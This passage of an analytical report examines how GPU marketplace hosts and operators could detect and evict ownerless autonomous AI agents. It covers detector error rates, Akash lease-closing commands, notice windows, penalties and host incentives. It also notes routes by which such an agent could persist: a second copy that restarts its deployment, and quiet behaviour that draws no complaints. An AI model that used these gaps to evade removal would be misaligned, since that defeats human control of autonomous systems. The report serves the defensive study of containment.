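If ownerless agents were rare, even a good detector would mostly flag ordinary customers. If one in 10,000 rentals were by an ownerless agent, a detector that never missed one but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary customers would flag about 100 of them along with the agent. Both figures are invented for illustration.

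The detector flags the agent. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999 rentals, which is about 100 ordinary customers. The chance that any one flagged rental is the agent is therefore:

1 ÷ (1 + 9,999 × 0.01) ≈ 1 ÷ 101 ≈ 1%

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a marketplace that evicted everyone the detector flagged would remove about 100 innocent tenants for each agent it caught. At 0.1%, it would still remove about ten. The rate would have to fall to 0.01% for a flagged rental to be as likely to belong to an agent as to an innocent tenant. Rahman and Tajdari measured a rate of 3.06% for a different task, spotting training, and that rate would produce about 306 false alarms for each agent. Nobody appears to have measured the rate for detecting ownerless agents.

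Running a second detector on the flagged rentals would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If its errors were independent and it also had a 1% false-alarm rate, about one innocent tenant would still be flagged along with the agent. But if a customer's work resembles an ownerless agent's closely enough to trigger one detector, it will probably trigger another.

A specific complaint changes the calculation much more. Suppose the complainant's records show that an attack came from a machine with five tenants, and that an ownerless agent among them was responsible. The same detector would flag the agent and an average of 0.04 innocent tenants. The chance that a flagged tenant is the agent would be 1 ÷ 1.04, or about 96%, because the detector has far fewer innocent tenants to flag. In practice the host would probably not need the detector, because its own traffic records might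 show which of the five was responsible.

### What keeps hosts from looking

Some marketplaces forbid hosts to look inside a rental. TensorDock, which rents out other people's machines much as Vast.ai does, has one of the clearest rules. Its *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) bars a host from accessing a customer's data, or any service the customer is renting, without TensorDock's prior written consent. A strict reading would rule out opening files, logs and memory, and probably listing processes too.

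A host that reads its own machine's power draw is hardly accessing a customer's service. Watching traffic also seems acceptable, since TensorDock waives its downtime penalties when a host's security systems detect malicious traffic and interrupt a customer. But a host that wants to end its contract over a customer's crimes needs "documented evidence of illegal activities", which it can't collect from inside the container without permission. A complainant's records may therefore be the best evidence a TensorDock host can get.

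Akash leaves more to the tenant. *How does Security work on Akash?*, an older Akash Network guide, advises tenants to decide whom to trust, for example by accepting bids only from hosts that a chosen auditor has approved. That may help a tenant avoid a nosy host, but it doesn't technically prevent the host they choose from looking inside the container.

Privacy law is another restraint, at least where the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. Under its *Data Processing Agreement*, Vast.ai may process personal data only on the customer's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise, and must hold any subcontractor that handles the data to at least the same standard. The definition of a subcontractor could include a host, but the agreement does not mention hosts. In its marketing post, Vast.ai says that the vetted data centres in its Secure Cloud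 programme all sign data processing agreements and undergo regular audits. It makes no such claim for its other hosts, so a data centre probably has more reason to be careful than someone with a GPU at home.

The GDPR protects people's data, and an agent's working notes are not personal data merely because they are private. But a host can't tell whether a folder contains model files or somebody's medical records before opening it. Under the exception for legal requirements, a court order could allow an inspection that a complainant's request could not.

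Encrypted execution, usually called confidential computing, is a technical barrier to a host reading a tenant's memory. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that the machine's owner can't extract, so an owner who copied it would get only scrambled data. The tenant can check that this protection is active before sending any data. NVIDIA has offered a version for GPUs since the H100, but consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 don't support it, so many home hosts can't offer it. The tenant also has to encrypt any files it stores on disk, or the owner can still read them.

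Even when a tenant's memory is encrypted, the host can see how much traffic leaves the machine and where it goes, and can measure the power draw at the cable. Encryption also doesn't prevent the host from closing the lease, disconnecting the machine or switching it off.

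## How a host removes a tenant

On Akash, a host removes a tenant by closing the bid that won the lease. The host can do this with one command and without anyone else's consent, unless the lease includes a notice period. Hosts on Vast.ai and io.net don't appear to have an equivalent command. They can still stop the machine, but only the marketplace company can end the contract early.

### Closing a lease on Akash

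An Akash host works with two systems that can show different states. The lease is an entry on the blockchain, which the host reads and changes with Akash's command-line tool, `akt`. The container runs in the host's cluster, a group of machines managed by a program called Kubernetes, which the host controls with `kubectl`. Akash Network advises hosts to compare the two systems before closing anything.

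The host first matches the workload's labels to its lease. The labels give the tenant's wallet, the host's wallet, and the numbers of the deployment, the group within it, and the order. All five should match one active lease. A tenant may have several deployments with the same host, so a host that uses a wrong number could end the wrong deployment.

An older guide by Akash Network follows the removal of a tenant who was running a Super Mario game. The manifest lists the image `pengbai/docker-supermario`, the tenant's wallet and deployment number 5905802. With the current tool, the host would close that lease like this:

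```
akt tx market bid close \
  --owner akash1n44zc8l6gfm0hpydldndpg8n05xjjwmuahc6nn \
  --dseq 5905802 --gseq 1 --oseq 1 \
  --from my-host-key --reason 10002
```

The `owner` is the tenant, and `from` names the key that signs the instruction, which must be the host's own. Other hosts therefore can't send this command, and neither can a complainant, even with strong evidence.

In the guide's example, the lease closed at block 5,906,491. According to Akash Network, a deployment's number is by default the number of the block in which it began, so this deployment was 689 blocks, or about 70 minutes, old when the lease closed. A complainant can usually date a suspect deployment the same way.

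Closing the bid also removes the manifest from the cluster. A host that may need evidence should save the manifest, the logs and any relevant files first.

The command occasionally fails because the host's bidding software uses the same wallet. The blockchain numbers each wallet's transactions, so if the host and the software both send one within the same six seconds or so, the numbers can clash and the host has to try again.

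Finally, the host checks that the container is gone by listing its active leases again, then its manifests and namespaces (the compartments where Kubernetes keeps each tenant's workload). The tenant should not appear in any of the three lists. If the lease has closed but the workload remains, Akash Network tells hosts to read the logs before deleting anything by hand. An outsider can see only the list of leases, but can reasonably ask the host for a copy of the other two.

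### No reason code for abuse

The host attaches a numbered reason when it closes a bid. Akash Network lists four:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10000 | The workload or its environment is unstable |
| 10001 | The host is retiring the hardware |
| 10002 | Unspecified |
| 10003 | The tenant did not send a manifest in time |

None of these codes is for abuse. A host that removes a container because it attacked other computers would have to choose 10002 or stretch the meaning of 10000.

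Hosts have the right to evict tenants for abuse. Akash Network's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an older page for Console users, lists a breach of the host's terms as one possible reason for a closed lease and states that each host decides which workloads to allow. The page advises tenants who want the exact cause to ask the host on Discord.

The codes seem to have been designed for confused tenants rather than complainants. Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (Akash Enhancement Proposal 39, or AEP-39, 2024) notes that tenants often blame the host when their own container failed or their money ran out. It proposed showing tenants why a lease had closed, and Akash completed the work on 10 June 2026.

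As a result, the ledger is a poor record of a tenant's past conduct. If ten hosts evicted the same wallet for scanning other people's networks, its record could look the same as that of a tenant whom ten hosts had dropped without explanation. Akash has room to add a code for abuse, since it reserves the numbers from 10000 to 19999 for hosts' reasons, but such a code would also let any host put an unproven accusation on a permanent public record. For now, a complainant who may have to approach a second host should ask the first to confirm in writing why it closed the lease.

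### What the tenant can do next

A deployment has one or more groups, and the tenant rents each group from a single host. When a host closes its bid, the group is paused, and other hosts can't bid on it until the tenant restarts it. The tenant can also close the whole deployment and create a new one, which is the Console's older advice.

The pause is a small obstacle. When a tenant closes a lease itself, the group stays open and the blockchain automatically creates a new order. After an eviction, a person or program with access to the tenant's wallet has to act before that can happen.

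If an ownerless agent's only running copy and only wallet key were in the container, nothing is left to send the restart instruction, and the group stays paused. If another copy is running elsewhere with access to the wallet, it can restart the group as easily as a person could. The host can't tell from the lease which is the case, though it may have found clues in the container's files before closing the bid.

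Closing one lease may also leave part of a deployment running, because a deployment can have several groups, each with its own lease and possibly a different host. A complainant should look up all the active leases under the tenant's wallet before treating an eviction as complete.

A host that evicts a tenant may end up with the same tenant again, because the reason it gave for closing the lease does not stop its software from bidding for that tenant in the future. Preventing this requires a rule that blocks the tenant before a lease exists.

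### Leases that require notice

Some Akash leases include a notice period called a reclamation window. Akash completed this feature, AEP-82, on 11 June 2026. Before then, a host could only close a lease without warning or wait for the tenant to leave, and tenants could not tell which hosts would give them time to move.

The host and the tenant agree on the window through bidding. If a tenant's order includes a minimum window, the blockchain rejects any bid that offers a shorter one or none. A host can also offer a window that the tenant didn't ask for. The length in the winning bid becomes part of the lease. By default, it must be between one hour and 30 days (720 hours), but a governance vote can change those limits.

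Under Akash Network's specification, a host ending a lease with a reclamation window first sends a message to start the reclamation. The blockchain then changes the lease's state from "active" to "reclaiming" and calculates a deadline. If the window is 24 hours and the host sends the message at 10:00 on Monday, it can close the lease from 10:00 on Tuesday, regardless of how long the tenant has been there.

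The blockchain checks every request to close a bid and rejects it if the host hasn't started the reclamation or the deadline hasn't passed. The rule has no exception for abuse, and the four reason codes are unchanged. The tenant can still leave at any time, and the lease ends immediately if the deposit runs out.

The tenant keeps paying the full price during the window, and the host can keep withdrawing what it earns. At Akash Network's example price of 0.01 ACT per block, a GPU costs about 6 ACT, or $6, an hour. A 24-hour window would cost the tenant about $144, and a 30-day window about $4,320. Unless the tenant added to it, the minimum deposit of about 5 ACT would run out after 50 minutes, before even the shortest window ended.

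Hosts offer a notice window only if they turn the feature on, so many evictions probably happen without one. Akash Network's *Reclamation*, the guide for hosts, describes a single setting that applies to all of a host's bids. A host that sets 72 hours to attract one cautious customer therefore promises 72 hours to every tenant who accepts one of its bids from then on. A host can keep the ability to evict at once by leaving the feature off, but it will lose customers who insist on notice.

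A host that has turned the feature on may also have trouble starting a reclamation, because version 0.1.1 of `akt` can close a bid but can't send the message that starts one. Akash Network therefore advises hosts to offer a reclamation window only if they have another supported way to send that message. A host that offered a window without one couldn't end the lease on the blockchain until it found one.

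The winning bid and the lease both record the window publicly, so complainants can look it up. The tenant can also see the deadline, so a host that starts a reclamation also warns the tenant.

### Stopping the container without closing the lease

The reclamation window restricts only what the host can do on the blockchain. The host still controls its own machine, so even on the first day of a 30-day window it can delete the workload from its cluster, block the workload's network traffic or switch off the power. Doing so may break its agreement with the tenant, but the blockchain cannot keep a container running.

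To stop a tenant's program from running again, the host has to remove the standing instruction to run it or set the number of copies to zero. Deleting only the running copy isn't enough, because Kubernetes is designed to replace containers that fail. Akash Network, for example, tells hosts to restart the host software by deleting its running copy, after which Kubernetes starts another.

Deleting a workload does not change the lease on the blockchain. Akash Network defines an active lease as one in which the tenant pays the host at every block, and the payments do not depend on any check that the container is running. A host that only deletes the workload will therefore keep earning from the lease. Akash Network doesn't state this outright, but its warning about leases that stay open after the program is gone supports the inference.

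However, the host's own software might close the lease. Akash Network's *Updates & Maintenance* tells hosts to stop that software before working on the cluster, because they may otherwise lose leases. This is probably because the software closes a lease when it detects that the tenant's containers have failed. If so, deleting one workload and leaving everything else running may soon end the lease, but cutting power to the whole cluster would leave the lease open because the software would stop too.

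| What happens on Akash | Container | Lease | Payment to the host | How the tenant gets new bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host closes the bid | Stops | Closed | Stops | Restarts the group |
| The tenant closes the lease | Stops | Closed | Stops | Automatically, through a new order |
| The deposit runs out | Stops | Insufficient funds | Stops | Creates a new deployment |
| The host starts a reclamation | Keeps running | Reclaiming | Continues at the full rate | Closes the lease |
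| The host only deletes the workload | Stops | Probably active, at least for a while | Probably continues while the lease is open | Closes the lease |

A tenant whose container disappears in this way can close its own lease. Akash Network suggests waiting 15 to 30 minutes in case the problem is temporary, then moving to another host. An ownerless agent that existed only in the deleted container couldn't close its lease, so its deposit would keep paying for a program that no longer ran.

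When an attack is in progress, it makes sense for the host to stop the container before dealing with the lease. If the lease has no reclamation window, the host can close the bid a minute later. If it has one, the host can start the reclamation, keep the workload off and close the bid at the deadline. The complainant gets relief at once, but the host has to decide what to do about the rent it collects while the workload is off.

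### Closing leases by image name

Akash Network's older guide includes a script that closes leases with unwanted images. Every five minutes, the script reads the manifests on the host's cluster, compares the image names with a list, and closes the bid for each match. It does nothing until the host fills in the list.

The two examples in the script are `packetstream/psclient` and `traffmonetizer/cli`. Both belong to services that pay people to carry strangers' traffic over their internet connections. A tenant who runs one on a rented machine is in effect reselling the host's bandwidth, and any complaints about that traffic will lead to the host's IP address.

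This method suits software that most people run from a standard image. It would catch an AI agent only if the tenant used an image whose name the host already knew. Broadening the search is risky because the script matches any part of a name. A host that added the word "agent" would also evict customers running `grafana/agent` or `datadog/agent`, ordinary programs for monitoring servers.

The script's transactions can also clash with those of the host's bidding software, which then has to restart. Kubernetes normally does this automatically.

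Akash Network now advises against automating closures in this way. The script ran an older command-line program inside the container that holds the host's Akash software, but that container doesn't include `akt` or the signing key it needs. Akash Network now recommends that hosts give an automated policy its own key with as few powers as possible, write exact rules for what to close, record every transaction, limit retries, and alert a person. It also recommends testing the policy without sending real transactions.

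Akash Network's current page on managing leases still lists blocking particular images among the tasks it covers, but it has no replacement script. A host can write its own script, but someone with one GPU at home may find it easier to close the occasional lease by hand.

### Vast.ai contracts run to a fixed date

When a tenant accepts a Vast.ai host's offer, the offer's end date becomes the end date of the rental contract, and the host can't move it earlier. Tenants can plan long jobs knowing that the host has committed to a period and a price, but the fixed date equally protects a tenant the host wants to remove.

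Unlisting a machine stops new rentals but doesn't remove existing tenants. Suppose a host has four A100 GPUs. One tenant rents two of them in January, with a contract that runs to 31 March. The host then sets a later end date for new contracts, and a second tenant rents the other two until 30 June. If a complaint about the first tenant arrives in mid-February, unlisting the machine will keep a third tenant out, but the first can stay for another six weeks. Switching the machine off would interrupt both tenants, and the second has more than four months left on its contract.

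A host can limit this problem by setting a near end date for its offer. If it never offers the machine more than a week ahead, no contract can have more than a week to run. However, extending the offer at the same or a lower price also extends every current contract on the machine, including that of the tenant the host wants to remove.

Vast.ai also lets a host announce unplanned maintenance, with a date and a duration. Tenants receive a message telling them to save their work. This gives the host a proper way to take the machine down for a while, but it doesn't end anyone's contract.

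The host administers the machine, so it can stop the tenant's container with Docker (the program that runs it), cut its connection or turn off the power. But the contract stays in force, and Vast.ai expects the tenant's instance to start again when the machine is back online. A host that deletes the container or keeps it off breaks its commitment and risks a penalty.

A host may be able to pause an interruptible tenant without touching the container by renting its own GPUs on demand, because tenants who pay the full on-demand price take priority over interruptible ones. Vast.ai lets hosts rent their own machines but describes this only as a way to test them, so a host should ask before using it for eviction. The tenant could also resume once the host's rental ended.

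A host who wants to end the contract early has to ask Vast.ai. The company almost certainly has the technical means to do this, because its software already stops, restarts and rebuilds containers on hosts' machines at tenants' request.

### io.net suppliers can disconnect the machine

io.net doesn't appear to give suppliers a command for ending a customer's job. The nearest equivalent to an eviction is for the supplier to stop the job on its machine or take the machine offline.

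Disconnecting the machine from io.net would cut off the customer's usual access. According to the company's *Overview* of its platform, the supplier's machine and the customer both connect to an io.net server, which passes traffic between them. The customer's program might keep running after the disconnection, however, and might still reach the internet through the supplier's own connection. To be sure of stopping it, the supplier has to stop the container or turn off the machine.

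A supplier who switches off a machine may remove only part of the workload. io.net lets customers combine many machines into one cluster, and designed its network to keep working when individual machines fail, so the rest of the job may keep running on other people's hardware. Only io.net can see the whole cluster and shut it down.

A supplier that pulls out a GPU to stop one job could lose its place on the marketplace. According to the support page *Why is my worker Blocked?*, io.net may block a machine if the number or model of its GPUs changes, because this could be a sign of tampering.

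io.net used to rent out whole machines on a self-service basis, which it called "bare metal". Its guide for those suppliers, *Bare Metal On-Demand Supplier Process*, covers how to reset the hardware securely after a booking. That would clear away whatever the customer had left behind, but only once the rental was over. io.net withdrew the self-service version on 1 October 2025 and now directs customers who want a whole machine to its sales team.

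## Whether a paid host has reason to act

A host that can evict a tenant may still prefer to keep the rent. On Akash, a host that evicts a tenant usually loses only the rent until the next one arrives, which is small compared with what it risks by ignoring a serious complaint. Some other marketplaces fine hosts for interruptions or lower their ratings, which can make an eviction cost many times more. But nearly all of a host's reasons to act come from complaints, and an agent that pays its rent and troubles nobody may never cause one.

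### What an empty GPU costs

Consider an Akash host with eight H100s in one machine. Akash Network listed the price of an H100 on its marketplace at about $2.73 an hour on 12 September 2026. It averages recent bids, weighted by how many GPUs each host has, so this is an asking price. It still seems realistic, because an index of actual H100 rentals at specialist GPU clouds stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

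If tenants rented all eight GPUs for a whole month (730 hours), the host would receive:

8 × $2.73 × 730 ≈ $15,943

A tenant with one GPU pays $1,993 of that. If the host evicts the tenant, it loses about $66 a day until it rents the GPU to somebody else, rather than the full $1,993.

Hosts earn very different amounts from other machines. The cheaper RTX 4090s on Vast.ai rent for about $0.29 an hour. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which is updated daily, put a typical RTX PRO 6000 workstation card on Vast.ai at $1.456 on 14 November. Akash Network listed the H200 at $3.85 in October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the newer B300 at $10.85 in late November.

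| GPU | Price per hour | Eight GPUs for a month | One GPU empty for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $0.29 | $1,694 | $7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | $1.456 | $8,503 | $35 |
| H100 | $2.73 | $15,943 | $66 |
| H200 | $3.85 | $22,484 | $92 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $63,364 | $260 |

These sums assume that every GPU is always rented, and they leave out electricity and the marketplace's fees. The B300 figure is probably much too high for a marketplace host. Clore.ai, another GPU marketplace, advertises an income of $24,728 a month for eight B300s in *Got a B300?* (2026), and it has no reason to understate earnings when trying to attract hosts.

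How long a GPU stays empty depends on demand, which has been strong. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and that the price of a one-year H100 contract had risen almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. H100 and H200 prices were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes. A host with these chips can probably find a new tenant within a day or so. A host with older consumer cards may wait longer but loses less per day.

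### What TensorDock charges for an interruption

TensorDock's agreement with its hosts puts a price on interruptions. Its tenants rent virtual machines instead of containers, but its hosts face much the same choice. The agreement dates from March 2024. TensorDock has since changed hands, joining Voltage Park, a GPU cloud company that planned to keep the marketplace open to outside suppliers. Voltage Park then merged with Lightning AI in January 2026, according to Cooley's *Lightning AI and Voltage Park Complete Merger* (2026). The agreement probably still applies, since it was still in TensorDock's documentation in November 2026.

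A TensorDock host at fault for an outage of two minutes to an hour owes five hours' earnings. For a longer outage, it owes five times what the server would have earned during that time. A host that interrupts a $1-an-hour rental for a day therefore owes 5 × $1 × 24 = $120. TensorDock passes this money to the customer, so a host that unplugged its server to stop an ownerless agent could increase the agent's balance.

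The penalty depends on what the whole server was earning, so a host that disconnects it to stop one tenant pays for all of them. At the Akash price, eight rented H100s earn $21.84 an hour, and a day offline would cost:

5 × $21.84 × 24 ≈ $2,621

TensorDock also keeps 25% of a host's earnings, which would leave about $11,957 from a full month. Penalties would exceed that after less than five days. The terms could be harsher for "Top Hosts", typically reliable hosts in data centres. TensorDock's *Downtime Compensation* (2024) raises the multiple to ten for them, but caps a customer's compensation at the previous month's spending. The policy doesn't override the agreement, so it is unclear which terms would apply in a dispute.

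A host that blocks an attack may avoid these penalties through TensorDock's exemption for malicious traffic. The exemption appears under the rule for short interruptions, so it may not cover outages of an hour or more. But a host can block one tenant's traffic without taking the server offline, and TensorDock counts downtime only when monitoring servers in several regions all detect that the machine is offline. The complainant's records would help the host if it later had to show why it blocked the traffic.

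Ending the contract is much less attractive. Even if the host has the documented evidence of a crime that TensorDock requires, it must give the company 14 days of free access to move customers' data to another supplier. For the eight H100s, the host would lose about $5,500 in income after TensorDock's fee. A host that gave the usual month's notice would presumably keep earning during that month, so a host could end up worse off by reporting a crime. Either way, the tenant could reappear on another supplier's machine. It makes more sense for the host to block the traffic and ask TensorDock to remove the tenant.

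A host could also schedule maintenance. According to TensorDock's *List your servers and monetize your idle GPUs*, hosts pay no penalty for downtime that they arrange two weeks in advance. Two weeks' notice is far too slow for an attack in progress, and the tenant could return after the maintenance.

### Ratings that fall when a machine goes offline

Vast.ai gives each machine a reliability score, which falls if the machine loses its connection or a tenant's instance won't start. A host that disconnects the machine or keeps one tenant's container off therefore breaks its contract and risks a lower score. Machines with higher average earnings lose more for time offline, so a host with eight H100s risks more than one with an old gaming card. Scheduling maintenance in advance reduces the loss.

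The score helps determine whether Vast.ai marks a machine as verified. Vast.ai's *Understanding Verification* states that the system typically favours uptime of at least 99.99%. That allows 4.3 minutes offline over 30 days, so a single ten-minute interruption would put a machine below that level. A lower score alone does not remove a machine's verification, but an active error does until the host fixes it and the system clears it, usually within one to two hours.

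Vast.ai's *Verification stages* also lists "Detected abuse or policy violations" among the common causes of losing verification, but doesn't specify whether this means abuse by the host or by a tenant. If it includes tenants, a host could lose its verified status by keeping an attacker, and that risk would partly offset the penalty for removing one. A host with such a tenant should report them to Vast.ai and keep a copy of the report.

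Other marketplaces have similar incentives. An older RunPod guide, *Maintenance and reliability*, warned hosts that any event outside scheduled maintenance that might affect customers would lower their score. According to Aethir's *Slashing Mechanism*, hosts must deposit Aethir tokens, and Aethir can take some of them if a machine goes offline. Each machine is expected to send a signal every minute to show that it is online. According to Clore.ai's *Server Rating System*, servers with higher ratings attract more rentals, and their hosts can charge slightly more. These rules help tenants when a host is careless, but they can also punish a host that interrupts a tenant for a good reason.

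### A proposed Akash limit on evictions

Akash does not currently fine hosts for evictions, but Akash Network's AEP 86, the proposed system for verifying hosts, would make frequent evictions costly. A host could reach either of the top two trust levels only if it had ended no more than 2% of its leases. The blockchain would check this formula:

completion rate = (all leases − leases the host ended) ÷ all leases

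The result would have to be at least 98%, a threshold that a governance vote could change. The blockchain would skip the check for hosts with fewer than ten leases in the period, which produces an odd pattern:

| Leases in the period | Evictions allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Any number |
| 10 to 49 | 0 |
| 50 to 99 | 1 |
| 100 to 149 | 2 |

A host with nine leases could evict all nine tenants and still pass, while a host with 49 would fail if it evicted even one. Small but active hosts would therefore have the strongest reason not to evict a tenant.

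The formula has no exception for abuse, and Akash could not easily add one because its reason codes don't identify abuse. The formula also appears to count leases that a host closes because the tenant never sent a manifest. If so, a few such tenants could use up a host's allowance before anyone complained about an attack.

The formula counts only leases that the host ended, so a host might be able to protect its rate by deleting the workload and waiting for the tenant to close the lease. The tenant's program would still stop, but the public ledger would show only that the tenant closed the lease. The rule could therefore make evictions harder for outsiders to see without making them less common.

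The penalty would be limited. An auditor would make the check when next certifying the host, and certificates for the top two levels would last 90 days, so a host could keep its level for up to 90 days after an eviction. After that, it could still qualify for the level below, which the Console would show to tenants by default, but it couldn't bid on orders that required a higher level.

### What a host risks by keeping the tenant

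For a host that owns its hardware, losing its internet connection is probably the most immediate danger. Suppose evicting a tenant with one GPU leaves that GPU empty for a day, while keeping the tenant might lead the internet provider to disconnect all eight of the host's GPUs for a week. Eviction would cost the host one GPU-day of rent, and disconnection would cost it 56. The host should evict if it thinks the chance of disconnection is greater than 1 in 56, or about 1.8%.

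If the tenant rents the whole machine, the host loses eight GPU-days by evicting it, and the threshold rises to 1 in 7, or about 14%. This makes it harder to get a larger tenant removed over an equally serious complaint. On TensorDock, a host might also face penalties for a preventable outage, which would make a credible threat of disconnection more persuasive.

A complaint to the firm that supplies a host's server or internet connection can therefore work even if that firm never disconnects anything, as long as the host believes it might. Hetzner's mass removal of Solana validators makes disconnection a believable threat for hosts that rent their servers. A host whose home internet provider has never enforced its rules has less reason to worry.

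Blacklists can hurt a host without anyone deciding to disconnect it. Network operators share lists of IP addresses that have sent spam or attacks, and many block traffic from those addresses automatically. Akash tenants generally share their host's address, so one tenant's attack could leave the others unable to reach some websites. Those tenants might leave, and the host could have trouble attracting new ones until it got the address off the lists.

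A formal legal notice may remove a host's defence that it did not know what the tenant was doing. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. It is less clear how the rule applies to an individual with a GPU, or to an attack launched from a container. A host may not be able to pass the risk to the marketplace. TensorDock, for example, disclaims responsibility to its hosts for customers' misuse of their machines.

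In a criminal investigation, the police might seize the machine. That is unlikely after a single complaint about network scanning, but it would cost the host far more than an eviction, because the host would lose the income from every GPU in the machine for as long as the police kept it.

Reputation gives a host only limited reason to evict an attacker. The ledger records nothing against an Akash host that keeps an attacker, and under the proposed rule, evicting the attacker would lower the host's completion rate. The host could still lose customers over a forum complaint, but only if they saw it and recognized the host.

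### What hosts have done about unwanted tenants

Hetzner gave up the rent from more than 1,000 validators over a breach of its terms, without accusing them of attacking anyone. But Hetzner is a large company with many other customers, while a small marketplace host may get most of its income from one tenant.

There is also evidence that some Akash hosts wanted to choose their tenants. In March 2023 the team behind Praetor, a program for managing Akash hosts, asked the network's community fund for about $50,000. Akash Network's *Praetor (Provider Client) Funding* describes the lack of content moderation as a major problem for hosts. The team proposed tools that would let hosts close leases, refuse particular wallets and ban images. The team had a reason to exaggerate the demand because it wanted funding for these tools, but the plan came from an existing Akash working group on moderation,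 which suggests that the concern was not just a way to win the money.

The script that closes leases by image name is further evidence of demand for eviction, though its examples are programs that resell a host's bandwidth. Reselling bandwidth harms the host directly, so the script's use is weak evidence of how hosts would treat a tenant that harms only strangers. Akash's ledger has no reason code for abuse, so it can't show whether hosts evict such tenants for it.

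Some hosting companies, known as "bulletproof" hosts, knowingly keep criminal customers. They promise to ignore complaints, or to move a customer's service when somebody acts on one. Dutch police shut down one of them, MaxiDed, in 2018, and Noroozian and colleagues (2019) analysed its seized databases in *Platforms in Everything*. MaxiDed had become a marketplace much like those for GPUs, offering servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies. Its profit margins were so thin that a small increase in costs might have made it unsustainable.

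An ordinary GPU host has less reason to protect a bad tenant than a bulletproof host, which sells tolerance of abuse. An Akash host agrees to a price before it learns what the tenant will run, so it takes on the risk of abuse without charging extra. If a complaint arrives, the host can replace that tenant with another who pays about the same.

More likely, the host never reads the complaint or doesn't think it worth the effort. Somebody with RTX 4090s at home earns about $7 a day from each card. The hour it takes to study logs could easily be worth more to that person than the day's rent, whether or not the tenant stays. A precise complaint is more likely to succeed, mainly because it saves the host work.

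### Would a well-behaved agent give a host cause to investigate?

A paid host would probably have no reason to act against an ownerless agent that pays its rent, attacks nobody and uses an ordinary amount of bandwidth, because such an agent would create none of the risks above. The internet provider would have no complaint to forward, and the host's IP address would stay off the blacklists. If the agent ran day and night and kept its deposit topped up, it would be one of the host's better customers.

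Looking for such agents would also cost hosts money. In the earlier example of one agent among 10,000 rentals, the detector flagged the agent and about 100 ordinary customers. If hosts evicted all 101, and each eviction left one H100 empty for a day, they would lose about $6,600 in rent and annoy 100 ordinary customers to remove one agent.

A host might still act on principle if a credible outsider showed that a particular wallet belonged to an ownerless agent. On Akash, acting would cost the host perhaps $66 for an H100, and it wouldn't have to give a reason unless the lease required notice. On Vast.ai, the host would have to break its contract or persuade the company to end it.

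The rent a host would lose by evicting a workload is small enough that a complainant could offer to cover it. That might help in a single, well-documented case, but a standing offer would give hosts a reason to evict ordinary customers and claim they were agents, which the complainant would struggle to disprove.

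## Removal by the company that runs the marketplace

If the host can't or won't remove a tenant, the complainant can go to whoever runs the marketplace. Vast.ai, io.net, TensorDock and a similar service called OctaSpace each have a central operator, which can probably stop any rental arranged through it. Akash has no such operator, since the operator of its Console controls only the accounts that tenants open there.

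### What the operators control

OctaSpace's *Terms & Conditions* (2026) let its operators suspend or end any account, any host's participation, or any "session" (OctaSpace's word for a rental). Under the terms, the operators also run the website and the software on hosts' machines, match hosts with tenants, and handle billing and disputes, although OctaSpace calls itself a decentralized network whose hardware has no single owner.

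Hosts have very little power to evict tenants. An OctaSpace host must not monitor what a tenant does or interrupt a session unless the hardware or network fails. A host that evicted an attacker on its own could lose its payment or its place on the marketplace. The operators don't watch sessions either. They rely on reports, including reports from hosts, despite the ban on monitoring. A host can still forward a complaint from its internet provider, since that requires no monitoring.

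The evidence for Vast.ai is more technical. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lists the systems in which the company most wants researchers to find flaws, including its web console, its billing, the engine that matches tenants with machines, and the "daemon", its program on hosts' machines.

Vast.ai can stop a tenant's containers without the tenant asking. It automatically stops an account's running instances when the balance reaches zero, and it could technically do the same in response to an attack.

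Vast.ai's instruction to stop a container still has to reach the host's machine. If a tenant deletes rented storage while the host is offline, Vast.ai frees the space later with an hourly job. A host that has lost contact with Vast.ai but is still connected to the rest of the internet might therefore keep running a container that the company has tried to stop. The complainant should ask for confirmation both that the account is closed and that the container has stopped.

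io.net's suppliers have already felt the effects of depending on its control plane. In May 2025 io.net warned that some older login tokens were expiring after 365 days, and that the affected machines could go offline until their owners obtained new ones. A month earlier it had given suppliers 18 days to replace Apple computers with M2 Pro, M2 Max or M2 Ultra chips before it stopped supporting them. io.net wasn't evicting customers in either case, but a supplier's machine evidently stays on the marketplace only as long as the company's systems accept it.

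### The attack on io.net's device records

An attack on 25 April 2024 showed how much depended on those systems. The attackers altered io.net's records of suppliers' devices. According to the company, they used exposed user IDs to carry out an SQL injection, which hides database commands in an ordinary request. A surge of changes to the records set off an alarm. io.net said the attackers never gained control of the GPUs.

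io.net added checks against SQL injection, improved its logging and introduced a login system that authenticated each user separately. Suppliers had to restart and update their software before their machines could reconnect. According to the company, the number of active GPU connections fell from about 600,000 to about 10,000.

The attack is weak evidence that io.net can stop a container, because changing a device's record doesn't stop the program running on it. The company's response is better evidence of central control, since a single change to the login system disconnected about 98% of the 600,000 listed GPUs. But many of those were probably fake devices that people had registered to collect rewards, so the drop overstates how many real machines were disconnected. Disconnection also doesn't necessarily stop a customer's program.

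### What the operators forbid

Vast.ai's acceptable-use rules are in its terms of service, according to the company's guide to its website, *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)*. The technical documentation of Vast.ai and io.net doesn't establish what conduct they ban or whether they must warn a tenant before suspending an account. A complainant should therefore check the current terms and quote the rule the tenant has broken.

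OctaSpace and TensorDock have detailed public rules. The table compares OctaSpace's terms with TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (2024).

| Conduct | OctaSpace | TensorDock |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking other computers | Banned | Banned |
| Spreading malware | Banned | Banned |
| Spam and phishing | Banned | Banned |
| Scraping other people's websites | Not listed | Banned |
| Mining cryptocurrency | Not listed | Banned without written permission |
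| Running an open proxy, which relays strangers' traffic | Not listed | Banned |
| Running an AI agent | Allowed where offered, but the tenant is responsible for it | Not mentioned |

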